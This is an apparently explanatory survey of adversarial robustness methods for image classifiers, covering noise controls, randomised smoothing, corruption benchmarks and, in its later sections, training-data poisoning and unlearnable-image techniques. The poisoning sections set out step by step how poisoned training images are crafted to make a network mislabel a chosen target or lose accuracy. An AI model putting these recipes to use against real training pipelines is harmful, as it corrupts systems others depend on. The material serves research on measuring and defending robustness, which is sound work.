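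Researchers can also prevent clipping by leaving room at both ends of the scale. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, they compressed the photographs' colours into the range 40 to 215 before adding changes of at most 40 levels, so neither the attack nor the control needed clipping.

### How many draws

A Gaussian control gives a slightly different answer each time. If a single draw changes the classifier's answer with probability p, the chance that at least one of K draws does so is

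1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each noise draw has a p = 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of K = 100 independent draws succeeds is 63%. The average over draws can therefore be very different from the worst of many draws. The average measures the effect of a change of this size without any search. The worst of K draws is itself a crude attack, and shows whether the attacker needed gradients or could have succeeded by guessing.

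Some researchers use the average itself as a measure of robustness. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods by the probability that predictions stay correct under random changes, rather than by whether a harmful change exists. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) defines this measure for a single image as the probability that a random change leaves the predicted label the same.

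One draw of noise per image is usually enough for an average over thousands of test images, but a claim about a single image needs many more. If 50 draws produce no errors, the true error rate for that image could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. Tan and colleagues use at least 50 draws per image in one of their methods for detecting attacks. The method estimates the noise in a suspicious image, generates random noise with the same statistics, and checks whether the image disturbs the network's internal responses more than the random versions do.

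### One noise level for several attacks

A single σ is a weak control for attacks of different sizes. Suppose a paper tests attacks at 2/255, 8/255 and 16/255 but adds noise only at σ = 8/255, and the noise causes no errors. This is strong evidence that the pattern matters for the 2/255 attack, because noise up to four times as large was harmless. It is weaker evidence for the 16/255 attack, because the noise may be only half as large as the attack. If the noise does cause errors, we learn little about the 2/255 attack, since smaller noise might have been harmless.

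The size of the noise should therefore increase with the size of the attack. McNeal and Ratan Murty do this well in their study of models that predict brain activity from pictures, raising the attack's L2 limit step by step and plotting the effect of randomised noise alongside it. The attacks sharply shift the predictions of ordinary models even at an L2 size of 1, while the noise has minimal effect at every size. Matching the noise to the attack separately for each image is even more important when an attack searches for the smallest successful change, because the size of that change varies from image to image.

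### Random noise has a pattern too

Independent Gaussian noise is a fine speckle spread evenly over the picture. Tan and colleagues observe that their attacks usually form clusters, so noise with the same mean and variance as an attack still differs from it in more than one way.

The arrangement of random changes can greatly affect how much harm they do. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) compares several random changes of equal energy on digits, clothing pictures and CIFAR-10. Some alter each pixel independently, some shift whole rows or columns, and some stay within the range of patterns already present in the image. The last kind typically does the least harm. An attack made of stripes might therefore do more harm than pixel noise only because it is striped, so random stripes would be a fairer control.

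The gap between attack and noise is smaller when the noise has the same value in all three colours of a pixel, as in *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning in vision-language models. With the equal weights of the linear example, the changes to red, green and blue then reinforce one another. For a 224×224 image, the gap falls from a factor of 388 to a factor of 224, although σ stays the same.

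Researchers can rearrange the attack's own values to make controls that match it more closely than Gaussian noise does. McNeal and Ratan Murty shuffle the values, which keeps their magnitudes but breaks up any clusters. Flipping the whole pattern upside down, as in the experiment with time-limited viewers, also keeps the clusters and stripes. If the flipped pattern is harmless too, the attack's effect depends on how it lines up with the picture.

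The noise must also be independent of the network, because Gaussian noise can itself be an attack. In *Network Moments*, Alfadly, Bibi and colleagues (2020) design Gaussian distributions to fool a particular network by choosing their mean and covariance.

### When the noise does nothing

If Gaussian noise used as a control is harmless, that supports the claim that an attack's pattern causes errors, but it may not support more specific claims about those errors. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* (Banerjee and Saifuddin, 2026) attacks vision-language models at 4/255 and finds that they lose more accuracy on questions about relations between objects, such as which is on the left, than on questions about single objects. Its control is Gaussian noise with σ = 2/255, clipped to ±4/255.

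The attack lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 85.7% to 70.0% on object questions and from 57.3% to 35.9% on relation questions. The noise changed LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by at most 0.05 points on either type of question, and changed it by at most 0.24 points for any of the five models. The noise has the same maximum change per pixel value as the attack, but its L2 size is at most about 48% of that of a change of 4/255 to every pixel value. The gap between attacks and noise is usually large, so doubling the noise would be unlikely to show that size alone caused LLaVA's errors.

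Banerjee and Saifuddin also conclude that the larger loss on relation questions comes from the attack and not from image corruption in general. The control can't show this, because it didn't corrupt the images enough to affect either kind of question. *Geometric Parrots* warns that noise too weak to matter gives a meaningless null result, and it checked its noise levels for this problem before testing any model on the images. A better test would increase the noise until LLaVA lost the same 15.7 points on object questions, then check whether it lost fewer than 21.4 on relation questions.

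## What do errors under fixed-variance noise say about the nearest adversarial image?

For most ordinary networks, even rare errors under visible Gaussian noise mean that an adversarial image lies very close to the clean one. Noise as small as an attack's perturbation rarely causes errors, but much larger noise causes some, and their frequency gives an estimate of how far the nearest error is from the clean image. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works out this estimate and compares it with the errors that attacks find.

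### From an error rate to a distance

The error set of a clean image is all the nearby images that the classifier gets wrong. We assume that the boundary of this set is flat, so the errors fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of the boundary. We write d for the L2 distance from the clean image to the boundary.

Gaussian noise moves the image in every direction at once, but only the movement straight towards the boundary affects whether the image crosses it. That movement is a single normal random number with standard deviation σ, however many colour values the image has. The noisy image is an error if this number exceeds d, so the error rate is

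μ = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z. Solving for d gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

For example, suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of noisy copies of a 224×224 colour image at σ = 0.1 (25.5 levels), which produces obvious grain. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is about 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy copy is σ√n = 0.1 × 388 = 38.8 away, 167 times as far. For a 32×32 colour image with the same σ and error rate, the boundary is still about 0.23 away, but a typical noisy copy is only 5.54 away.

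An L2 change of 0.23, spread evenly over the larger image, moves each value by only 0.15 levels, which is too small for an 8-bit file to store. The file could store a change of the same L2 size by changing about 3,500 of the 150,528 values by one level each.

The distance also grows very slowly as errors become rarer.

| Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Distance to a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
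| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |
| One in a billion | 0.60 |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a billion therefore moves the boundary only 2.6 times as far away.

### How closely real networks match

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on three CIFAR-10 networks and two ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest misclassified image within an L2 distance of 1.

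Most results were close to the half-space prediction, including those for networks trained on noisy images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted. The match is good evidence that the formula gives the right scale. However, each plotted point is a median over 50 images, and the true nearest error may be closer than any the attack found.

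Single images can deviate much more from the formula's prediction. For one CIFAR-10 image, 0.21% of noisy copies at σ = 0.04 were labeled "frog". The formula then predicts an error at distance 0.115 (the paper gives 0.081, which doesn't match its own error rate), and the attack found one at 0.159. For a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were labeled "miniature poodle". The formula then predicts an error at 0.25, and an attack aimed at one chosen label found one at 0.19. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. The formula would predict an error that close only if about 38% of noisy copies were misclassified.

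The digit network of Mądry and colleagues is an exception. It is robust to small L∞ changes, but at σ = 0.3 it labelled only 78.2% of noisy digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the cut-off the network applies to each pixel. A cut-off halfway between black and white cancels changes of up to 0.3, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 still flips about 5% of fully black or white pixels. The boundary of such a network is far from flat, so its errors under noise are a poor guide to the nearest adversarial image.

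### What the isoperimetric theorem guarantees

Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that applies to an error set of any shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let E be any measurable set of errors, and let μ be the probability that a noisy copy of the clean image falls in E, for independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and no clipping. Let ε* be the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest point of E. Then

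ε* = 0 if μ ≥ ½

ε* ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ) if 0 < μ < ½

and the two sides of the second line are equal if E is a half-space. The result follows from a more general form of the inequality, in which the probability that a noisy copy lies within t of E is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ). Setting t to −σΦ⁻¹(μ) makes this probability at least Φ(0), or one half.

With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. This holds for every classifier, but the distance is measured from a noisy copy, and the theorem does not limit the distance from the clean image.

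A clean image can be much farther from the nearest error than its noisy copies typically are. On a 224×224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.1 has an L2 size of about 38.80, which varies by only about 0.07 from draw to draw. If a classifier is right about every image within 38.96 of the clean one and wrong about every image beyond that, about 1% of noisy copies are errors. The median noisy copy is then only 0.16 from an error, within the theorem's limit of 0.23, but the clean image is 38.96 from the nearest one.

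No known network behaves like this. The evidence that clean images have errors nearby is that measurements match the half-space formula, since the theorem alone can't show that such errors exist.

The theorem is more informative about the noisy images. Ford and colleagues attacked 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and found median distances to an error close to the maximum that the theorem allows. These networks could therefore become much more robust around noisy images only by making fewer errors under noise. Adversarial training reduced those errors on CIFAR-10.

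### Why random testing can miss a nearby error

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that random noise detects adversarial weakness poorly. They found successful attacks on ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier, for 94.2% of images. They then tried 2,000 random changes of up to ten times the attack's L2 size on each of those images. At least one of these changes caused an error for only 2.5% of the images.

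The two results are compatible because Ford and colleagues raised σ until errors appeared, whereas Sutton and colleagues tied the noise to the size of the attack. If noise has ten times the L2 size of the nearest error, then σ = 10d/√n, and on a 224×224 colour image a flat boundary is 38.8 standard deviations from the image, so two thousand draws would not reach it. Noise would have to be 167 times as large as the nearest error to cause errors 1% of the time.

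On CIFAR-10, random noise caused errors more often than a flat decision boundary would allow. When the noise is ten times the size of the attack's change, a flat boundary would be 5.5 standard deviations away, and 2,000 draws should almost never cross it. Yet at least one draw caused an error for about 41% of the attackable images. Some boundaries may curve towards the image. The attack may also have missed closer errors, since a flat boundary at about 60% of the reported distance would produce at least one error in about half of such tests.

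### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses the same geometry to build a classifier with guaranteed robustness from an existing one. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the original classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives the largest L2 radius within which this label is certain to stay the same, given only how often the original classifier returns each label under the noise.

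With two classes, the proof is short. Suppose the original classifier labels a share p of the noisy copies "cat", with p above one half. An attacker who changes the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Of all the classifiers that label a share p of the original cloud "cat", the one that loses the most "cat" answers after this move has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image, so after the move the share of "cat" answers is

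Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

This stays above one half as long as

‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p)

The right-hand side is the certified radius, R. With more than two classes, R is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is a lower limit on the share of the most common label and p_B is an upper limit on the share of any other label.

Since Φ⁻¹(p) = −Φ⁻¹(1 − p), the two-class radius equals Ford and colleagues' distance when the error rate is 1 − p. At σ = 0.1 and p = 99%, both are 0.23. This is an estimate of how far away an error lies for the original classifier, while for the smoothed classifier, no change smaller than this can alter the answer.

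A program can't compute p exactly, so it estimates a safe value in four steps.

1. It classifies 100 noisy copies and picks the most common label.
2. It classifies another 100,000 noisy copies and counts how many get that label.
3. From the count, it computes a lower limit on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the lower limit is above one half, it returns the label and the radius. Otherwise it gives no answer.

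For example, if 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree at σ = 0.25, the lower limit on p is about 0.989 and the radius is 0.57. Even if every copy agrees, the lower limit is only 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, so the largest radius the program can certify is 3.81σ. Reaching 4σ would take more than twice as many copies.

### The cost of a larger σ

More noise raises the largest possible radius, but it also hides detail that the classifier needs. Cohen and colleagues trained networks on noisy ImageNet photographs and tested them on 500 images, and the table gives their results. Certified accuracy is the share of images classified correctly with a radius at least as large as the one shown.

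| σ | σ in levels | Largest possible radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified, 0.5 | Certified, 1.0 | Certified, 2.0 | Certified, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 0.95 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 128 | 1.91 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 255 | 3.81 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

A summary table in the paper lists σ = 0.5 for the 19% at radius 2.0, but this must be an error, because no radius above 1.91 can be certified with σ = 0.5.

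These radii are very small compared with the noise. At σ = 0.25, the noise on a 224×224 image has an L2 norm of about 97, roughly a hundred times the largest radius that can be certified at that σ. But the noise typically moves the image by only 0.25 in any one direction, so an attacker who puts the whole change into a single direction needs only a few σ to move most of the noisy copies across a decision boundary.

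The guarantee covers even less under an L∞ limit. On a 224×224 image, a radius of 0.95 covers an L∞ limit of only about 0.6/255. Covering RobustBench's ImageNet limit of 4/255 would require a radius of 6.1, and therefore a σ of at least 1.6 times the range from black to white.

Smoothing fits the benchmark's L2 limit better. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues certified 43% of images at a radius of 0.5, using σ = 0.5, with 66% accuracy on unattacked images. Larger images tolerate more noise, because doubling the width and height lets a program average blocks of four pixels, so both σ and the certified radius R can double. But changing every colour value by a given amount then also produces twice the L2 distance, so the certified change per colour value stays the same.

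### Smoothing since 2019

Recent systems usually remove noise from each noisy copy with a diffusion model, then classify the result. The proof still holds because it applies to any classifier, including one that removes noise first. Removing noise makes the predictions agree more often and improves accuracy at a given σ, but it doesn't change the ceiling of 3.81σ for 100,000 copies.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces some remaining errors to diffusion models that misestimate how much noise to remove. It reports that training the classifier to tolerate the resulting distortions gives the best certified L2 accuracy to date on MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) adapt the noise removal to each image and account for this in the proof, which improves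 both certified and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets σ vary between images. That could ease the trade-off in the table, since an image near a boundary needs a small σ to keep its label, while an image far from a boundary can use a larger one. The proof becomes harder because an attacker who changes the image might also change the σ selected for it.

Smoothing remains slow, and its guarantees have a small chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that a 0.1% chance of error is unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing it requires a larger number of noisy copies. The paper instead limits how much the network's output can change for a given change in the image, which gives a guarantee without random sampling. It scales this method to networks with billions of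 parameters.

### Noise levels in the corruption benchmark

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) uses much stronger noise than attack limits allow. Its ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five severity levels each. It measures average accuracy under these corruptions, not worst-case accuracy.

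The table gives the Gaussian noise levels in yamle, a software library that includes an adapted copy of the benchmark's code. The L2 sizes are for 224×224 and 32×32 colour images, and all sizes are before clipping.

| Severity | σ, ImageNet-C | L2 size | PSNR | σ, CIFAR-10-C | L2 size | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 31 | 21.9 dB | 0.04 | 2.2 | 28.0 dB |
| 2 | 0.12 | 47 | 18.4 dB | 0.06 | 3.3 | 24.4 dB |
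| 3 | 0.18 | 70 | 14.9 dB | 0.08 | 4.4 | 21.9 dB |
| 4 | 0.26 | 101 | 11.7 dB | 0.09 | 5.0 | 20.9 dB |
| 5 | 0.38 | 147 | 8.4 dB | 0.10 | 5.5 | 20.0 dB |

The mildest ImageNet-C noise is five times as large in L2 norm as a change of 4/255 to every value. The mildest noise for CIFAR-10 is only about 1.3 times as large as a change of 8/255 to every value, but it is over four times RobustBench's L2 limit of 0.5. *ConwayNet* (2026) uses the same five ImageNet-C levels and adds four stronger ones, up to σ = 1.20.

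JPEG compression can distort noise scores. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files. Ford and colleagues tested a noise-trained Inception v3 at the highest Gaussian severity and got 57% accuracy when they added the noise directly, but only 10% on the published files. Two networks' noise scores are therefore comparable only if both were tested on the same version of the images.

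### Does accuracy under noise predict accuracy under attack?

Measuring accuracy under noise can help identify a weak defence, but it can't replace testing with an attack. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. If a defence seems to move errors much farther from the image but doesn't improve accuracy under noise, the attack used to test it may have missed the nearer errors. This check can also wrongly flag a defence that works, as the digit network shows.

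Better performance under noise is weak evidence that a network resists attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had broken, on a benchmark of small everyday image changes that includes noise, blur and tilting. The defended network still changed its answers 41% less often than the undefended one.

Results for training on noisy images are mixed. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved robustness to attacks, but less than adversarial training did. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found large gains on ImageNet-C but only slightly better accuracy under attack. Sutton and colleagues found that it did not significantly reduce vulnerability on CIFAR-10 and that it greatly lowered ordinary accuracy.

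The half-space formula helps explain why the gains against attacks are often small. If training reduces a network's error rate at σ = 0.1 from 1% to 0.01%, the distance to the boundary grows only from 0.23 to 0.37. Increasing it to 0.5 would require an error rate below three in ten million. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need to try about ten million noisy copies of each image without a single error.

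## How are limits set when training images are altered?

An attacker who poisons a training set faces two limits, one on the size of the change to each image and one on the poisoned fraction, which is the share of training images the attacker may alter. Many papers borrow the size limit from test-time attacks, usually 8/255 or 16/255. Others measure size differently or set no size limit, partly because the viewers who must not notice the changes are different for poisoned images than for test-time attacks.

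### Who has to be fooled

An attacker who alters training images usually has to get them past a curator who checks labels. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) imagine a security system that learns to classify luggage. The attacker wants the system to pass one particular bag as safe and can alter a small part of the training set. A person looks briefly at every training image and gives the altered ones their correct labels. The attacker in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) doesn't need access to the dataset and can leave altered images on the web until a program collects them. In both cases the curator has no originals to compare against, so an altered image only has to look like an example of its labeled class.

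*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests an automatic filter that groups the images of each class by their activations in a network's last hidden layer. If the images fall into two distinct clusters, the filter discards the smaller one. A pixel limit gives an attacker little protection against this filter, because a faint pattern can change an image's activations a lot. The poisoned fraction matters more, because an attacker who altered over half of a class could make the filter discard the clean images.

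Sometimes the owners of images alter them to stop others from training on them, so there is no curator to fool. Researchers call these images unlearnable. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, want an altered selfie to have no obvious defects so that it can still serve as a profile picture. The size limit benefits the owner, who would ideally alter every image.

### What the poisoned fraction counts

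Papers differ in how they define the poisoned fraction. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds poisoned images to a clean training set and reports the number of poisoned images per clean image. If that ratio is r, poisoned images make up r/(1 + r) of the mixed set, so a ratio of 1 means that half the set is poisoned.

A small share of the dataset can be a large share of one class. The algorithm of Geiping and colleagues alters only images from the class that the attacker wants the network to predict. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, CIFAR-100 has 500, and ImageNet has about 1,300 in most classes. The table applies these class sizes to three papers that use the attack, including *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025).

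| Study | Dataset | Images altered | Share of the dataset | Share of the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | ImageNet | about 1,280 | 0.1% | nearly all |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 125 | 0.25% | 25% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 500 | 1% | 10% |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 750 | 1.5% | 15% |

The attack that poisons the smallest share of its dataset, only 0.1%, also poisons the largest share of its class. A curator who opened the folder for that class would find hardly any clean images.

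### Fewer images or smaller changes

Each training step adjusts the network using the average gradient over the training images. If the attacker alters a share λ of the images, they contribute λ times their average gradient to the total. If the attacker alters half as many, their average gradient must be twice as large to contribute the same amount, and the limit on the size of each alteration restricts how large that gradient can be.

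The limit also affects how many images the attacker can use. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, point out that some images are unusable because no change within the limit turns their gradient in the direction the attacker wants. A looser limit should make more images usable, and a larger poisoned fraction gives the attacker more images to try.

In CIFAR-10 experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, the attack succeeded more often as they increased the number of poisoned images from 1 to 70, and less often when they made the added pattern fainter.

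### Targeted clean-label poisoning

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the trained network to mislabel one chosen image, which the attacker can't alter. Shafahi and colleagues start from a base image b, such as a frog, and a target t, such as an aeroplane. They look for the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖₂² + β‖x − b‖₂²

where f(x) is the list of activations just before the network's output layer. The left-hand term makes the frog resemble the aeroplane to the network, and the right-hand term keeps it looking like a frog to people. There is no fixed limit. They tune β until the picture looks realistic enough to fool an unsuspecting viewer, and the size of the change is whatever results.

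Another version of the attack replaces the β term with an L∞ limit of 2/255, taken from an earlier study for consistency. With either constraint, one altered image among 1,801 was enough to make the network mislabel the target every time. But the setting was very favourable to the attack, because only the last layer of a network that separated dogs from fish was retrained. That layer had 2,048 weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit every image. Fitting the altered image's label rotated the boundary between the classes by 23 degrees on average, which put the target on the wrong side.

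A single altered image failed when Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers. The network adjusted its earlier layers so that the altered frog's activations returned to those of other frogs, while the aeroplane's activations stayed the same. To prevent this, they used about 50 altered images and blended the target into each one at 30% opacity. This made the network label a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials.

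Blending in a second picture at 30% opacity changes each colour value by 0.3 times the difference between the two pictures. The change can reach 76 levels out of 255, almost five times a 16/255 limit. Shafahi and colleagues still judge that the added picture is often hard to recognise in CIFAR-10 images, though it becomes noticeable at 50%. They expect an auditor to miss it if the auditor doesn't know the target and doesn't see all the altered images side by side. This is plausible for a single frog image, but the same faint aeroplane would be easier to notice across 50 of them.

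They also suggest adding the target to the scene, for example by showing the aeroplane flying in the background of a frog picture. The change would be visible and large in any norm, but a curator would still take the picture for a genuine photograph of a frog.

Geiping and colleagues use a fixed limit and a different method, which also works on networks trained from scratch. It has four steps.

1. A program takes a trained network and computes the gradient that would teach it the wrong label for the target image.
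2. It picks training images that already carry that wrong label and adds small random changes to them.
3. It adjusts the changes until the summed gradient of these images points in nearly the same direction as the gradient from the target. The measure is one minus the cosine of the angle between them.
4. After each adjustment, it clips every change to the limit.

When someone later trains a network on these images, each training step also pushes the network towards the wrong answer for the target. Geiping and colleagues usually alter less than 1% of the training images. They allow an L∞ change of up to 16 levels, with a limit of 8 levels for their ImageNet attack. They say they limit the change so that the labels stay correct. Liu and colleagues instead justify such limits as a way to keep the altered images visually similar to the originals.

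A limit of 16/255 is probably lower than it needs to be to keep the label correct, since people with enough time still recognised most photographs at 32/255. Keeping the image similar to the original is a stricter aim, but a curator without the original can't check it. Neither aim justifies 16/255 in particular, and later work mostly copied the limit. Pawelczyk and colleagues, for example, set the bound for their 750 images to "16" without giving a scale or a reason, though they presumably mean 16/255, as in the attack they were copying.

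### Attacks on overall accuracy

Some attackers want the network to do badly on everything. Gradient Canceling, the method introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, begins with a network that another program has deliberately damaged by editing its weights. It then looks for images that would make training settle on that damaged network. Training settles where the average gradient is zero, so the images have to satisfy

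(1 − λ)g_clean + λg_poison = 0

where both gradients are averages, computed at the damaged network. With λ = 1.5%, the poisoned images must pull about 66 times as hard as the clean ones, in exactly the opposite direction. It is easy to see why a small fraction and a tight size limit don't go together.

Even with no limit on how much each image can be altered, a few poisoned images may not be enough for an attack to succeed. The 2023 paper proves this for logistic regression, a simple classifier with two labels. Let t be the classifier's score for the correct label of a poisoned image. The image's pull against the clean data, measured along the direction of the weights, is t/(1 + eᵗ). This peaks at about 0.28, when t is about 1.3. At larger t, the classifier already labels the image correctly with confidence, so training on it has little effect. If the clean images pull with strength c along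 the same direction, the attacker needs at least c/0.28 poisoned images per clean one, whatever their pixels look like. The threshold depends on how error is measured, and for least-squares regression any fraction of poisoned images above zero is enough.

For a CIFAR-10 network that started at 95% accuracy, the estimated threshold was 129 poisoned images per 100 clean ones, but most of the accuracy loss occurred with far fewer. Accuracy fell by 13.7 percentage points with 3 poisoned images per 100 clean ones, 16.4 points with 10, 18.3 points with 100 and 20.0 points at the threshold.

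Pawelczyk and colleagues ran Gradient Canceling on CIFAR-10 with no limit on the change to each image because, they explain, strong poisons are hard to make under a limit with so few poisoned images. Accuracy was 81.7% with 750 poisoned images, 77.2% with 1,000 and 69.6% with 1,250. Retraining for ten epochs (passes through the data) without the poisoned images gave 89.2%.

They accept that attacks with unlimited changes may not be realistic. But they were testing unlearning methods, which try to remove the influence of chosen training images from a finished network, and unlimited changes are reasonable for that test because nobody has to overlook the images. The 81.7% result isn't directly comparable with their targeted attack at 16/255, though, because without a limit an altered picture of a truck may no longer look like a truck, and a curator could notice.

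### Unlearnable images

Huang and colleagues make images unlearnable by adding noise that reduces the network's error, whereas an ordinary attack increases it. Their program trains a network for a few steps, adjusts the noise on each image to reduce the network's error, and repeats this until the error rate is very low. A network later trained on the images has little error left to reduce, so it learns little about what they show. They limit the noise to 8/255 in L∞, which they call imperceptible based on earlier adversarial research. The viewing tests described earlier don't support this as a general claim.

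The effect depends heavily on the share of images altered. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, with separate noise for each training image.

| Training images altered | Trained on all the images | Trained on the unaltered ones only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 40% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| 80% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| 100% | 19.9% | – |

When 80% of the training images are altered, those images still contribute almost nothing, but the remaining 10,000 clean images are enough to train a decent network. This is a problem for anyone who wants to spoil the whole dataset, but less so for a person who only wants to protect their own face and alters all their own pictures. Huang and colleagues altered every training picture of 50 people in a face dataset that also contained 10,525 others. The trained network recognised the 50 people in 16% of clean test pictures and the others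 in 86%. It could still tell fairly well whether two pictures showed the same person, because it had learned from the other people's pictures what distinguishes faces.

### Fresh noise for each image, or one pattern per class

Papers on unlearnable images use random noise as a baseline, and its effect depends almost entirely on whether images of the same class share the same noise. Huang and colleagues drew random values between −8/255 and 8/255. The network learned normally when each image had its own noise, but when each class, such as cats or dogs, had a single random pattern, it learned little of use in the later stages of training, although stopping after about 15 epochs avoided much of the harm.

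In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) cite CIFAR-10 accuracies of about 90% when each image gets fresh noise and about 10%, the level of guessing, when all images in a class share one noise pattern. The noise is equally large in both cases, so matching its size would not reveal the difference.

A shared pattern harms training more than fresh noise of the same size because the pattern predicts the label. Suppose the noise has a typical size of 4.6 levels, as random values between −8 and 8 do. Averaging the 5,000 cat pictures shrinks fresh noise by a factor of √5,000, or about 71, to less than a tenth of a level, but leaves a shared pattern at 4.6 levels. A network can therefore detect the pattern with a single filter and label every training cat correctly without learning what a cat looks like. It then fails on clean test images,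 which lack the pattern. With fresh noise, the network would have to memorise each image's noise separately, which is harder than learning what cats look like. Gaussian poisoning, the subject of the next section, hardly affects accuracy because it uses fresh noise.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that anyone can also recover a shared pattern by averaging the images of a class, and should then be able to remove it.

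A pattern shared by all the images in a class must be strong enough to disrupt training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues gave each class one Gaussian pattern with an L2 size of 1, about 4.6 levels per value on a 32×32 image. A ResNet-18 network trained on these images reached only 18.5% accuracy. With an L2 size of 0.5, it reached 93.8%, so the weaker pattern did no harm. The effect also depends on the type of network. At a size of 1, accuracy was 10% for a DenseNet but 87% for an EfficientNet, so results for a random baseline on one network may not hold for another.

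Their own method falls between the two kinds of noise, because each image gets different noise but all the noise in a class follows the same rule. The program starts with a few rows and columns of Gaussian values, fills in the rest by computing each value as a fixed weighted sum of the other eight in a 3×3 window, and scales the result to the L2 limit. A filter built from the same weights gives zero on any noise that follows the rule, so a network can recognise the class easily even though no two images share a pattern. ResNet-18's accuracy was 11.8% at an L2 size of 1 and still only 14.3% at 0.5. The noise must have a simple link to the label, but its patterns don't have to repeat.

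Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set an L2 limit of 1 for 32×32 images and 3 for the 96×96 images of STL-10. Both limits correspond to a root-mean-square change of 4.6 levels per value. They use L2 to compare all the methods at the same perturbation size, but the perturbations still differ in visibility because their patterns range from fine speckle to large coloured blocks.

### Changes outside the usual limits

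A small limit also makes the noise easier to defeat, because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that adversarial training with an L2 limit of 0.5 raised accuracy on their altered images to 81%, the same as on clean images, although their noise had a size of 1. In *CUDA*, Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023) tested another kind of noise, made at 8/255 to resist this defence. Accuracy was 48% when the defender trained against changes of 4/255, but rose to 79% when the defender trained against changes of 8/255.

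Sadasivan and colleagues therefore blur the images instead of adding small noise. They argue that larger noise would ruin the pictures, whereas blurring can change pixel values much more and leave the content recognisable. Each class has its own secret random filter, in which one weight is 1 and the others are random numbers between 0 and a blur setting (0.3 for CIFAR-10). In a 3×3 filter with that setting, the neighbouring pixels would supply slightly over half of each new value on average. Accuracy fell to 18.5% with ordinary training and to 44% with L∞ adversarial training.

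They chose 0.3 because it blurs less than 0.5 and still withstands a defence that they designed to undo the blur. Attack difficulty set this limit, as it did some of the early test-time limits. A blurred frog keeps its label and wouldn't look suspicious in a set of 32×32 thumbnails, but people may not want to post blurred pictures of themselves.

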